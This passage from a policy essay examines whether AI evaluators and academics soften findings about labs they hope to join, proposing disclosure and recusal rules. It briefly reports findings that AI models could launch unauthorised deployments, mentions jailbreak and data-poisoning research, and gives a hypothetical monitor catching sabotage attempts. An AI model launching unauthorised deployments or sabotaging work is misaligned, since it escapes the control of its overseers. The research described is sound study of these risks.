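2.8σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reports in the two groups, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors across reports. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

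With 10 reports by evaluators on labs they later joined and 100 other reports, the smallest difference in average leniency that the comparison could reliably detect is about 0.93 standard deviations (2.8 × √(0.1 + 0.01)). A difference that large would mean that the average report by a later hire was more lenient than about 82% of the others, if the errors are normally distributed.

The effects in other professions were much smaller, at about 0.1 standard deviations for credit ratings and about 0.18 for patent examiners' grant rates (converted to the same scale).

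| Reports on a later employer | Other reports | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 270 | 2,700 | 0.18 |
| 860 | 8,600 | 0.10 |

The first row is about the size of METR's whole published record of 22 assessments, assuming that two involved a later hire. That split is hypothetical, but a more balanced one wouldn't help enough. Even if half of the assessments had involved later hires, the smallest detectable difference would be 1.19 standard deviations.

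Collecting more reports by evaluators whom labs did not later hire hardly helps. With 10 reports by evaluators whom labs did later hire, even an unlimited number of other reports only lowers the smallest detectable difference from 0.93 to 0.89. The limit is the number of reports by later hires, and organisations that want to keep their staff will want that number to stay low.

METR would take more than 17 years to produce 110 reports at its average pace of about six assessments a year. It has said it is increasing the speed and quantity of its evaluations, and if it tripled the pace, 110 reports would take about six years. Researchers could also pool reports from several organisations, but those organisations measure different things, and converting findings about hacking and alignment to one scale adds error.

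The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if every report were independent, and reports by one person tend to resemble each other. If each evaluator wrote five reports and the errors in any two reports by the same evaluator had a correlation of 0.3, the 110 reports would carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. The smallest detectable difference would then rise from 0.93 to about 1.4.

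A small study could also mislead by finding a statistically significant result. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and a researcher compares 10 reports with 100. She has only about a 6% chance of a significant result, and the measured difference would have to be at least 0.65 standard deviations, more than six times the true effect. About one in five significant results would point the wrong way, suggesting that evaluators whom labs later hired had been tougher. A study of a dozen reports is therefore very weak evidence that evaluators favoured their future employers, or that they didn't.

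Some designs can detect smaller differences with the same number of people. In one, two evaluators independently assess the same model, and only the two reports in each pair are compared. This removes differences in model and access, which cause much of the variation between reports. If the correlation between the two evaluators' errors is 0.8, 10 pairs can detect a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the unpaired design. But pairing would double the cost of each assessment, and a correlation as high as 0.8 is a guess.

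An experiment could also test whether evaluators favour labs they hope to join, using single judgments instead of whole reports. An evaluation organisation could ask its staff, in confidence, which labs they would like to work for. It could then give them transcripts of models' behaviour, attach a lab's name to each at random, and ask whether the behaviour is a cause for concern. If 40 evaluators each judged 50 transcripts, half of them under the name of a lab they hoped to join, there would be 2,000 verdicts. If about half of the verdicts were "concerning", that would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 6 percentage points between the labs they hoped to join and the others. The smallest detectable difference would be somewhat larger if evaluators differ in how they react to the names.

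Lab names are assigned to transcripts at random, so neither the quality of the models nor the labs' hiring could explain a difference in scores. But experienced evaluators might recognise a model from its style, and people who know they are in an experiment may take more care than usual. The experiment also wouldn't show whether evaluators stop testing early or never ask for a damaging log. A null result would therefore show only that a lab's name doesn't affect how staff score transcripts. That would still be worth knowing, and an organisation could find out in a few weeks.

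### How much published criticism of labs proves

Without a proper test of independence, people tend to cite harsh reports as proof of it. One good example is METR's study of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, but probably could not yet hide them from a serious investigation.

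This is strong evidence against the claim that evaluators who depend on labs for access can't criticise them. It is weaker evidence that they don't soften their criticism, because a softened report can still be unfavourable. For example, an evaluator might call a risk moderate when the evidence supported calling it severe. The reassuring part of METR's conclusion may well be accurate, but only later evidence can show whether METR got the balance right.

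How far such a report should move someone's opinion depends on how unwelcome the finding was, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an organisation softens its findings. She expects an organisation that doesn't soften them to publish a report this critical 90% of the time in these circumstances, and one that does to publish it 60% of the time. After reading the report, she should lower her estimate to about 22%. If the finding were so unwelcome that she expected a softening organisation to publish it only 10% of the time, her estimate should fall to under 5%.

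The four companies probably minded METR's report less than its conclusion would suggest. They had agreed to take part, and 80,000 Hours commended them for it. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws within a day of its discovery. METR reached the same conclusion about all four companies and showed no sign of favouring one over the rest, though it could still have been equally lenient towards all of them.

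The UK institute's record is similar in some ways. Its red team has published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method of attacking models' safeguards, as well as work on poisoned training data and the misuse of AI agents. The institute also reports that it has found new vulnerabilities and worked with labs to reduce them. These results are awkward for the companies concerned, but they also show great technical skill. Someone who hoped to join a lab's safety team would have good reason to publish them, so they fit the skill-signalling hypothesis as well as they fit indifference to lab jobs.

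Outsiders see only part of the institute's work. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute publishes research but also works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats, and Irving writes that much of its influence on policy is behind the scenes. Its most damaging findings about a lab may therefore never become public. A mild public record on a lab could mean that the institute was lenient, that it kept the worst results secret, or that the lab did well.

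Critical reports would be more convincing if readers knew which evaluators had something to lose by writing them. An evaluator who publishes a damaging conclusion about a lab while hoping to work there has shown some independence, because she has risked much more than a colleague who doesn't want a job there. Readers can't currently tell these reports apart because nobody publishes which evaluators were considering lab jobs at the time.

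## Academics who may later work for a lab

Academics seldom have a contract to assess a lab. Labs largely set the terms on which evaluators work, as Kalkar and colleagues argue. But a professor can test a publicly available model without asking its developer, and if she has tenure, she keeps her job whatever the labs think of her. That makes her more independent than most evaluation staff. However, she also influences what the public learns about AI in ways no contract covers, and many of her students want to work at labs.

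### What academics decide

Researchers can help a lab through the questions they choose, even if they don't soften any findings. Suppose a doctoral student could spend a year either checking whether a lab kept its published safety commitments or making the lab's safeguards cheaper to run. Both projects are worthwhile, but the second would probably look better in an application to that lab. If she chooses it, there will be no study of the lab's commitments for anyone to check for bias.

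Academics also review each other's papers, usually anonymously. A reviewer can ask for more experiments before accepting a paper that criticises a lab, accept one that praises the lab without asking for any, and give respectable reasons both times. Governments and journalists ask professors for advice, sometimes at short notice and with no written record. A professor might also tell a student to postpone a chapter that criticises a lab until the student has a job offer, which could be sound career advice but would still delay the criticism.

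The incentive is probably strongest for junior researchers. A lab job is worth far more to a doctoral student with no permanent post than to a tenured professor, so V in the earlier inequality is larger for the student. But the professor also has an interest in her students' careers, since good placements help her reputation and attract applicants. As with evaluators, the prospect of a lab job can also make academics more rigorous.

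### Internships, part-time jobs and open offers

An academic may come to work for a lab in several ways. A doctoral student may spend a summer there as an intern, which lets the student and the lab try each other out. A professor may work for a company one day a week while keeping her professorship, or spend a sabbatical year there. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the faculty of the Vector Institute in Toronto has included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI at companies such as Uber and Nvidia.

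A lab may also tell a professor that she can join whenever she likes. Such an offer could influence her for years, but unlike an internship or a sabbatical, it never appears on a CV. Her students' job applications don't appear there either, though her interest in those is less direct.

Most new AI PhD graduates seem to go into industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that 70% go there directly, but that figure comes from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) and is now several years old. "Industry" covers all kinds of companies, including banks and start-ups, so the share who join frontier labs must be smaller.

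More recent data comes from the affiliations on published papers, though these show collaboration rather than job moves. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers process human language. About 28% of the papers had at least one author from industry, and in 2024 more than a third did. Around nine in ten of the papers with an industry author also had an author from outside industry, so many academics in this field already know people at companies that might hire them.

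If most doctoral students will work in industry, readers learn very little from a statement that one of them might do so. For the disclosure to be useful, the student would need to name the lab and say whether they have applied, interviewed or received an offer.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

The best-known study of these ties is about money more than future jobs. Abdalla and Abdalla named it after Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's effort to recruit scientists who would argue against regulation. They write that funding universities helped tobacco companies look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer researchers' questions and find sympathetic academics to use. They argue that it can do the same for large technology companies, whether or not the companies intend it. They don't claim to show intent, because they had nothing comparable to the internal documents,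 released in litigation, that provided the evidence against the tobacco companies.

For evidence, they searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A tie could be a grant or award, funding during the professor's own training, or any past job, including an internship.

| Group | Company funding as a professor | Any tie | Any tie, as a share of the whole group |
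|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Those who had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The first two columns of percentages leave out professors whose websites gave too little information. The 97% for AI ethics would be 65% if none of those professors had ties and 98% if all of them did. "At least 65%", which is still high, is therefore a safer summary.

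The companies don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers for funding. Of the 83 professors working on AI of any kind for whom there was enough information, 48 (58%) had received company funding, the same share as among ethics researchers.

Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions from those without, so their findings don't show that ties altered results. A professor could also count as tied because of one internship fifteen years earlier. They accept that most academics are well-intentioned and say that the four elite universities they studied may be unusual. But they argue that repeated contact with companies can shift people's views without anyone noticing, and that funding affects which questions researchers ask.

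The objection seems right about what the data prove. The survey shows how many professors have had ties. But a rule for choosing independent experts that excluded everyone who had ever taken money from a large technology company would exclude at least 47% of the professors at these four universities, and probably many more.

### Do industry ties predict conclusions?

In some other fields, industry money is associated with favourable findings. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies wholly funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies without industry funding. They also cite a study which found that medical trials were more likely to report positive results when the lead researchers had financial ties to the company. Both findings are about money researchers had already received, so they don't show how hoping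 for a job affects a researcher.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this for AI papers. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two large conferences. They found that academics led most of the joint work with industry, and that the content of this work did not differ significantly from that of other papers. This is some evidence against the worry that companies dictate what their academic partners study, but papers on the same subject can still differ in how favorable they are to a company's product. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another, which could reflect a shared point of view or just similar methods.

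The closest recent evidence comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the papers in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Undisclosed ties were also common among the papers' reviewers and editors. A fairly small group of scientists with long-standing relationships accounted for the pattern, so editors could presumably have found reviewers without ties.

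The papers with company ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. This supports the concern about researchers' choice of questions, but companies may have preferred to work with people who already studied other topics. The pattern also doesn't show that anyone changed a conclusion.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this kind of preference "industrial selection". A company supports researchers whose honest views suit it, without interfering in their work, and the support helps their careers. Hiring could work the same way. If labs offered internships mainly to students who thought well of them, those students would publish more and become professors more often. Views in the field would then become more favorable to labs, even though no researcher had softened what they said.

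Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe how an acceptable choice of method can favour a company. In a study of Facebook and the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect) was 0.015, which would normally count as significant. The researchers then corrected for having tested many outcomes, which raised it to 0.076, and called the result not significant. Yet Meta had used a threshold of 0.1 in earlier research on the platform's benefits. The correction was good practice, and the problem is the difference in standards. An academic who hoped to join a company could apply a strict standard to evidence of harm and a looser one to evidence of benefit, and a reader who saw only one of the papers would find nothing wrong.

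Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' papers before and after they join a company. To study the effect of a prospective job, a researcher would instead compare the last year before the move with earlier years, as Lourie did with stock analysts. Academic papers far outnumber evaluation reports, but most AI papers don't assess a particular company, so it could still be hard to find enough that assess an author's later employer.

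### What conferences and funding agencies require

NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, require authors to disclose conflicts. Under NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors of accepted papers must list financial relationships from the previous 36 months, such as sabbaticals and part-time jobs, and any revenue "paid or promised to be paid". A signed contract for a future job probably counts as a promise of revenue. It's unclear whether an unaccepted offer counts, and an application almost certainly doesn't.

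ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* is broader and requires authors to disclose "financial or other substantive conflicts" that people could reasonably think had influenced the paper. An open offer from a lab whose model the paper evaluates would seem to qualify, and perhaps an interview would too, but an author who left them out could say that no rule mentioned offers or interviews. The programme chairs and the integrity chair see the disclosure when the author submits the paper. Reviewers don't, though the published version must include a short statement.

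Conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers mostly cover past jobs. NeurIPS keeps reviewers from judging papers by people at any institution where they have worked in the last three years, including as a consultant for one day a week. ICML also uses three years, but it generally treats an internship as a conflict only with the people the intern worked with, so a former intern could review a paper by another team at the same lab. Neither conference lists a pending job as a conflict. Both let reviewers declare other personal conflicts that only the programme chairs can see, which would suit someone who doesn't want her university to know that she is looking for a job.

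US research agencies go further when academics review grant applications. A panellist at the National Science Foundation has a conflict with any institution where she is seeking or being considered for a job, or where her spouse or anyone in her household is looking for work. If that institution appears in a proposal, she must stop work at once and contact the agency. The National Institutes of Health does not let a reviewer assess or discuss an application from an institution where she is interviewing or has recently interviewed. Its reviewers certify their conflicts before and after the meeting, which should reveal any interview arranged in between.

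Both agencies therefore treat a job search as a conflict before there is any offer. A university that wants its disclosure policy to cover lab jobs could borrow their wording, which professors who review for these agencies already have to follow.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has written rules for academics who advise on general-purpose AI models. Its scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities, and can warn the office about a model that may pose risks across the EU. The panel dates from 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission says the panel has 60 members, most of whom work in academia.

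*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars a member from working for or having a contract with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during her two-year term, if this could affect her independence. She must also publicly declare her interests and update the declaration whenever her circumstances change. If she breaks these rules, the AI Office can dismiss her.

The declaration form is an annex to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Applicants list jobs, consultancies and research support from the past five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close family. A final question covers "any other elements" that people could see as undermining their independence. Members also promise to report any changes, including to their "upcoming activities". A declared interest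 doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. If officials find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or exclude the person from particular meetings, drafting work and votes.

The form does not mention job applications or offers. A cautious member would report an interview under the final question, but another could leave it out and argue that no question required it. The independence requirement also ends with the term, so it doesn't stop a member from joining a lab the next day. Signing a contract during the term for a job that starts afterwards would probably break the requirement, since the member would have a contract with a provider while still on the panel.

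A conflict matters more in some of the panel's tasks than in others. A formal warning about a model needs a majority of the members, so one lenient member out of 60 would seldom change the result. For an opinion, however, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work, along with two contributors. A rapporteur with the support of a third of the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a lab, but might not do so if they wanted a job there.

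The table shows how the four sets of rules would probably apply to someone whose work concerns a particular company. Where the rules don't address a case, the entries are interpretations.

| Situation | NeurIPS authors | ICML authors | NSF panellists | EU panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works there part-time now | Disclose | Disclose | Conflict | Barred |
| Worked there two years ago | Disclose | Disclose if relevant | No conflict | Declare |
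| Has signed a contract for a future job | Probably disclose | Disclose | Conflict | Probably barred |
| Has an open offer | Unclear | Probably disclose | Conflict | Probably declare |
| Has applied or had an interview | Nothing required | Perhaps disclose | Conflict | Probably declare |
| Supervises a student who is interviewing | Nothing required | Probably nothing | Nothing required | Perhaps declare |

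### A professor whose student is interviewing at the lab

Suppose a professor on the EU panel is the rapporteur for an opinion on a lab's safety claims, and one of the professor's doctoral students has a second interview at the lab next week. The lab says its monitoring caught 190 of 200 sabotage attempts in tests, or 95%. An appendix mentions 20 more attempts that the lab left out as unrealistic. The monitoring caught 4 of those, so including them would lower the rate to 194 of 220, or 88%. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether to include them.

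She has no financial interest in the lab, and its recruiters may not know she is working on the opinion. But she wants her student to get the job, and she may worry that a harsh opinion would hurt his chances. She could write that the exclusions "seem reasonable" and believe it. Without the interview, she might have reported both rates and asked the lab for the 20 transcripts.

The student is not a close family member, so the panel's form doesn't specifically require her to mention him. She should still tell the panel's secretariat, preferably before she looks at the data. Because declarations are public, she should speak to him first and leave out his name. If he is her only student close to graduating, people could identify him anyway, so she should ask whether the secretariat can record the details privately.

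The secretariat could then ask one of the two contributors to decide about the 20 excluded attempts without knowing what the professor thinks. This would take perhaps a day and would deal with the judgment most open to influence noticed so far. It wouldn't help with questions she fails to ask, so replacing her as rapporteur would be safer if another member knows as much about monitoring.

A stricter rule that made professors step aside whenever one of their students was interviewing at the lab in question could exclude many experts. Suppose each professor has two students graduating a year and 30% of these students interview at a given lab. If the students decide independently, 51% of professors would have at least one student interviewing there in any year (1 − 0.7²). The rule would then exclude about half of the available experts for part of the year, and many of them would be the people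 who know most about the lab's methods. It seems better to require all these professors to declare the interviews and to replace only those who would lead the work or make its closest judgment calls.

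## Disclosing job prospects and stepping aside

A rule on job prospects can require an evaluator to disclose that she may go to work for a lab, and to recuse herself from judging that lab while the possibility is open. Recusal is more disruptive, because her organisation can lose a trained person in the middle of an assessment. Policies for AI evaluators rely mostly on disclosure, but experiments suggest that disclosure can do harm on its own.

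### What disclosure does to advice

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each student got a suggestion from an adviser who had looked more closely. Advisers who earned more for an accurate guess from the student suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for a high guess suggested about $20 if the student didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the student did.

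Students trusted the suggestions less after a disclosure, but they didn't discount them enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They earned less than students whose advisers had the same conflict but didn't disclose it, while advisers who disclosed earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discounting they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have given fair warning.

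A reader of an evaluation report is in much the same position as those students. The evaluators have spent weeks with the lab's logs, while the reader has seen only a few pages. If a footnote reveals that one of six authors was interviewing at the lab, the reader can't tell whether to lower a reported detection rate of 95% to 94% or to 80%. A colleague with access to the logs could check, so an evaluator should disclose first to someone who can recheck her work or take her off it.

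The experiment is only a rough guide to how professionals behave, because its advisers were students who had no reputation to protect and could not avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments with real money in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Both mandatory and voluntary disclosure led more advisers to turn the conflict down so that they could report having none.

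An evaluator can't give up her employability, but she can choose when to apply for a job. If she has to disclose applications, she may wait until her current assessment is over. Waiting probably helps, because the stock analysts and some of the rating analysts described earlier were most lenient toward their future employers in their last year before moving, when job talks were most likely. But an evaluator who waits three weeks to apply may want the job just as much during those weeks, and she has nothing to disclose.

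### The contact that starts the duty

US federal law has dealt with this problem for decades. Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, an executive branch official commits a crime if she knowingly takes a personal and substantial part in a matter that affects the finances of an organisation where she has arranged a job or is negotiating for one. The law in effect treats the prospective employer's financial interest as her own. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if she broke the law wilfully. For example, Darleen Druyun discussed a job with Boeing while she was buying its aircraft, which the law clearly forbids.

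The ethics regulations in 5 CFR part 2635, subpart F, apply earlier, as soon as an official is "seeking employment". She is doing so if she sends an unsolicited application, gives any answer except a refusal to an employer who contacts her about a job, or discusses possible work with an employer, even if nobody has mentioned a position or a salary. An official who tells a company to ask again when her current project is over is therefore seeking employment. Merely requesting an application form does not count. If she applies and hears nothing, she is no longer considered to be seeking employment after two months.

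The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has a similar rule for audits. An audit team member who is seeking or discussing a job with the client, or has a specific offer from it, must promptly tell the firm. She must also leave the audit until she has rejected the offer or stopped pursuing the job. Colleagues who learn that she is considering such a job should tell the firm too.

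The federal trigger would suit AI evaluators fairly well. It applies before the first interview, but it depends on an event with a date and usually a written record. If the rule applied only after an offer, an evaluator could spend weeks interviewing with a lab while scoring its models. A rule triggered by the mere hope of a job would be impossible to check and might disqualify much of the field.

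| Event | US executive branch officials | Suggested rule for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| She hopes to work at the lab but has contacted nobody | No duty | No duty, but she can ask for other work |
| The lab's recruiter writes and she ignores or refuses the approach | No duty | Report it if the lab knew she was assessing it |
| She tells the recruiter to ask again after the project | Step aside | Stop work and report it |
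| She sends an application | Step aside, for two months if she hears nothing | Stop work and report it |
| She has an interview or negotiates terms | Step aside; the criminal law also applies | Stop work and report it |
| She or the lab ends the discussion | May return, unless the agency extends the recusal | May work on later assessments, but not this one |

Job approaches that an evaluator refuses don't give her a conflict of interest, but some are still worth recording. A well-known researcher may get mass emails from recruiters every week, and her organisation would learn little from a list of them. But if a manager at the lab she is assessing asks her over lunch whether she'd consider joining, her organisation should know even if she said no, because the manager may have asked others on the team too.

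The rule also has to cover assessments of a lab's competitors. Suppose an evaluator has applied to Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI. A harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, and Brezis's argument about regulators who favour one firm suggests that the evaluator might be too strict. She might also be lenient if she would be happy to work at either company. Barring her from assessing any lab would mean losing an evaluator, so she could report the application and let someone else decide what she works on. That person might let her run tests but not compare the two companies' safeguards.

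Any rule triggered by contact with an employer would miss some conflicts. Patent examiners were also lenient towards firms near the ones that later hired them, and they had probably never contacted many of these. Before choosing who will lead an assessment, an organisation could also ask people in confidence whether they expect, within the next year, to apply for a job at the lab being assessed. It couldn't verify the answers, but a "yes" would be a good reason to have someone else lead.

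### Whom she tells, and how soon

The STOCK Act of 2012 requires senior executive branch officials who file public financial disclosures to notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job outside government or agreeing to take one. If there is a conflict or the appearance of one, they must also file a statement of recusal.

Three days is too long to allow for disclosure in many AI assessments. METR's first embedded assessment lasted three weeks, or about 15 working days, so an evaluator who took all three days to disclose a conflict could work with it for a fifth of the assessment. In the six-day investigation at OpenAI, she could do so for half the time. A better rule would require her to stop work at once, which she can do without telling anybody why, and to give notice by the end of the next working day.

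It would be better for an evaluator to give notice to a named conflict officer who isn't on the assessment than to her line manager. The manager decides on her pay and may resent losing her, and in a small organisation he may be discussing a job with the same lab himself. A deputy would receive the notice if the officer has a conflict too, and the head of the organisation would give notice to its board. The officer should tell the team only that the evaluator has left the assessment, because an evaluator who expects gossip may not disclose a job prospect.

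Financial audit firms must also make disclosures. Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, applies before a firm accepts a new client and every year afterward. According to Charnock and colleagues, the firm must disclose in writing all relationships that could reasonably bear on its independence, discuss their possible effects, and affirm that it is independent. A team member's job talks with the client could be such a relationship.

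The firm makes these disclosures to the audit committee of the client's board. The counterpart for AI would be a lab's safety committee, but the lab is also the prospective employer. The lab doesn't need the names of evaluators who have applied, and a list of them could show its managers whom they can influence. It would be enough for the evaluation organisation to state in writing that it has checked for job talks and dealt with any it found.

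Another option is a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such registers as one of several safeguards for people who audit frontier labs, and they could help prevent both real and apparent conflicts. This seems right for past jobs, shares and paid advisory roles, because these interests last for months or years and readers may want to look them up.

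A public register of job applications would do more harm than good. It would reveal which evaluators had failed to get a job, and it would give people who were only curious about a lab a strong reason to hide their interest. An organisation could instead keep the entries confidential and publish yearly totals, such as nine notices received, seven people removed from assessments and two allowed to continue on conditions. An organisation with ten employees might have to combine several years' totals to keep individuals from being identified.

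The lab's recruiting system usually holds the best record of job contacts. An assessment contract could require the lab's legal staff to state, before publication, whether the lab had any recruiting contact with the team during the assessment. The evaluators would consent to this in advance, and the answer would go only to the conflict officer. This would catch a forgotten or hidden application, though not an informal conversation. Without such a check, disclosure depends only on people reporting themselves. Self-reporting worked poorly among the stock analysts in Lourie's draft, whose reports disclosed no talks about jobs.

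### What stepping aside involves

An evaluator who steps aside should stop all work on the lab, including choosing tests, scoring results, drafting or reviewing the report, and briefing officials. She should also leave the team's chat and lose access to its files, because a casual remark that a result looks weak can influence the colleague scoring it.

Her recusal does not address the work she has already done. Under the accountants' code, the firm considers what further checks it needs on the recused person's earlier work for the client. In an AI assessment, a colleague could rescore the unclear runs she classified and recheck any threshold she changed. The review should start some time before her first contact with the lab, since she may have thought about the job for weeks before applying. It will seldom reveal a test she chose not to run, so the colleague should also ask what else she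 could have tested.

A strict rule could remove the only person who understands a system. US law lets the official who appointed an employee give her written permission to continue if she has fully disclosed her interest and it isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for cases where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts. People who have recently left a frontier lab could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit, and auditors would have to justify and prominently disclose any such departure from best practice.

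The same compromise could work for an evaluator with a pending application. She could explain how a monitoring system works, or repair a test that only she can run, while a colleague decides what the results mean. But Brundage and colleagues note that a lead auditor could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Similarly, if the applicant is the only person who understands the results, her colleague may just approve whatever she tells him. The organisation should then bring in someone from outside or say in the report that it couldn't check that part independently.

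A job offer can also create a financial stake. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any equity they have. Labs often pay partly in equity, so an evaluator who has accepted a lab's offer may expect to own shares in it within months. A rule limited to current shareholdings would not cover her, even though her interest in the lab's success is much the same as a shareholder's, and probably larger than that of a colleague with a few shares.

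Recusals would probably be manageable for a larger organisation. Suppose each member of a six-person embedded team applies to some lab once every two years, and each application keeps that person off that lab's work for three months. If a quarter of the applications go to the lab where the team works, each member is unavailable about 3% of the time, and at least one of the six is unavailable about 17% of the time. If all the applications go to that lab, the second figure rises to 55%, and the organisation would need a trained substitute. These figures assume that people apply independently, but several might apply at once when a lab expands.

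The recusal also needs an end point. For US officials, it normally ends when either side turns the other down, but the agency can extend it. An evaluator whom a lab has just turned down may resent the lab or hope to apply again next year. Keeping her recused until the current assessment ends avoids both problems, and it is a small burden because most assessments last weeks or months. For a continuous assessment, of the kind Anthropic has committed to hosting, she could instead stay recused until the next public report is out.

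### What AI evaluators and AI laws require now

METR states on its About page that it mitigates conflicts of interest where possible and discloses any unmitigated ones in its reports on companies. This commitment isn't limited to particular kinds of conflict, so it would cover a job application. But an evaluator who steps aside has arguably mitigated her conflict, so the report would not have to mention it. Readers would still benefit from knowing, since she may have shaped the work before stepping aside.

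Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) goes further on recusal. Apollo bars anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating it. An accepted job offer with a share grant would surely count as a financial interest. An application might not, because the applicant has no claim on the lab's money yet. Apollo could remove the doubt by treating a prospective employer's financial interests as the evaluator's own, as US law does.

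AEF-1 is an evaluation standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the results. SecureBio, a member that helped write the standard, discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the work. It also discloses other potential conflicts relevant to an assessment. These would include an evaluator's job talks with the lab, but she might not think to mention them unless asked.

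The forum has also set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage relevant conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties to the lab. They should also avoid payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome. This last condition would rule out a job promised in exchange for a mild report, but not a job an evaluator hopes for, unless the lab had made clear that it depended on her findings.

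Governments mostly address conflicts of interest in general terms. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least signal any potential conflicts in producing and reporting their results. Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice calls for "independent" evaluators, and the Illinois law SB 315 calls for an "independent" audit. Neither requirement mentions talks with a lab about a job, so it is unclear whether an evaluator who has applied to the lab would still count as independent.

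The EU code and the Illinois law also make the lab responsible for finding an independent evaluator. A lab has good reason to reject an evaluator who owns shares in a competitor, but little reason to object to one who wants to work for the lab itself. Regulators could address this by specifying that nobody counts as independent of a company while seeking or discussing a job there. The evaluation organisation would still count as independent if it had taken that person off the work.

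| Rule | Who has the duty | Likely effect on an evaluator who has applied to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| METR's public commitment | METR | Mitigate the conflict or disclose it |
| Apollo Research's policy | Apollo | Recusal if Apollo considers the application a financial interest |
| AEF-1 | Evaluation organisations that adopt it | Disclosure, if they treat the application as a potential conflict |
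| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Labs that sign the code | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "independent" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Unclear, for the same reason |
| 18 U.S.C. § 208 and subpart F | US executive branch officials | Recusal if the evaluation directly and predictably affects the lab's finances |

The last row already covers employees of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who are federal officials. An evaluation that could delay a model's release would probably affect the lab's finances in the way the rules require, though a study of an old model might not. The rules generally don't apply to the staff of outside companies that test models for the center. Two people could therefore work on the same evaluation and apply to the same lab but have different duties. The center could fix this by putting the federal definition of seeking employment into its contracts.

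Charnock and colleagues think that disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness is likely to be particularly important, because excluding everyone with prior connections to a lab would leave too few experts. The same argument applies to job prospects, which even more people may have. But "proportionate" gives an evaluator little guidance when a recruiter messages her, because she needs to know which reply would require her to stop work the next day.

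### A model clause

An evaluation organisation could adapt the following clause for its staff policy, and a university could use it with a research integrity officer as the recipient.

1. This clause applies to anyone who plans, carries out, scores, writes up or reviews an assessment of a frontier lab.
2. You have a job prospect at a lab if you have applied to work there, have discussed possible work with the lab or its recruiter, have answered an approach with anything except a refusal, or hold an offer. "Work" includes consulting, internships and board seats.
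3. If you have a job prospect at a lab that you are assessing, stop work on the assessment at once and notify the conflict officer in writing by the end of the next working day. Notify the officer of a job prospect at any other frontier lab within three working days.
4. The officer will keep the notice confidential and take you off all work on that lab. A colleague with no job prospect there will recheck your judgments from 30 days before the first contact onwards.
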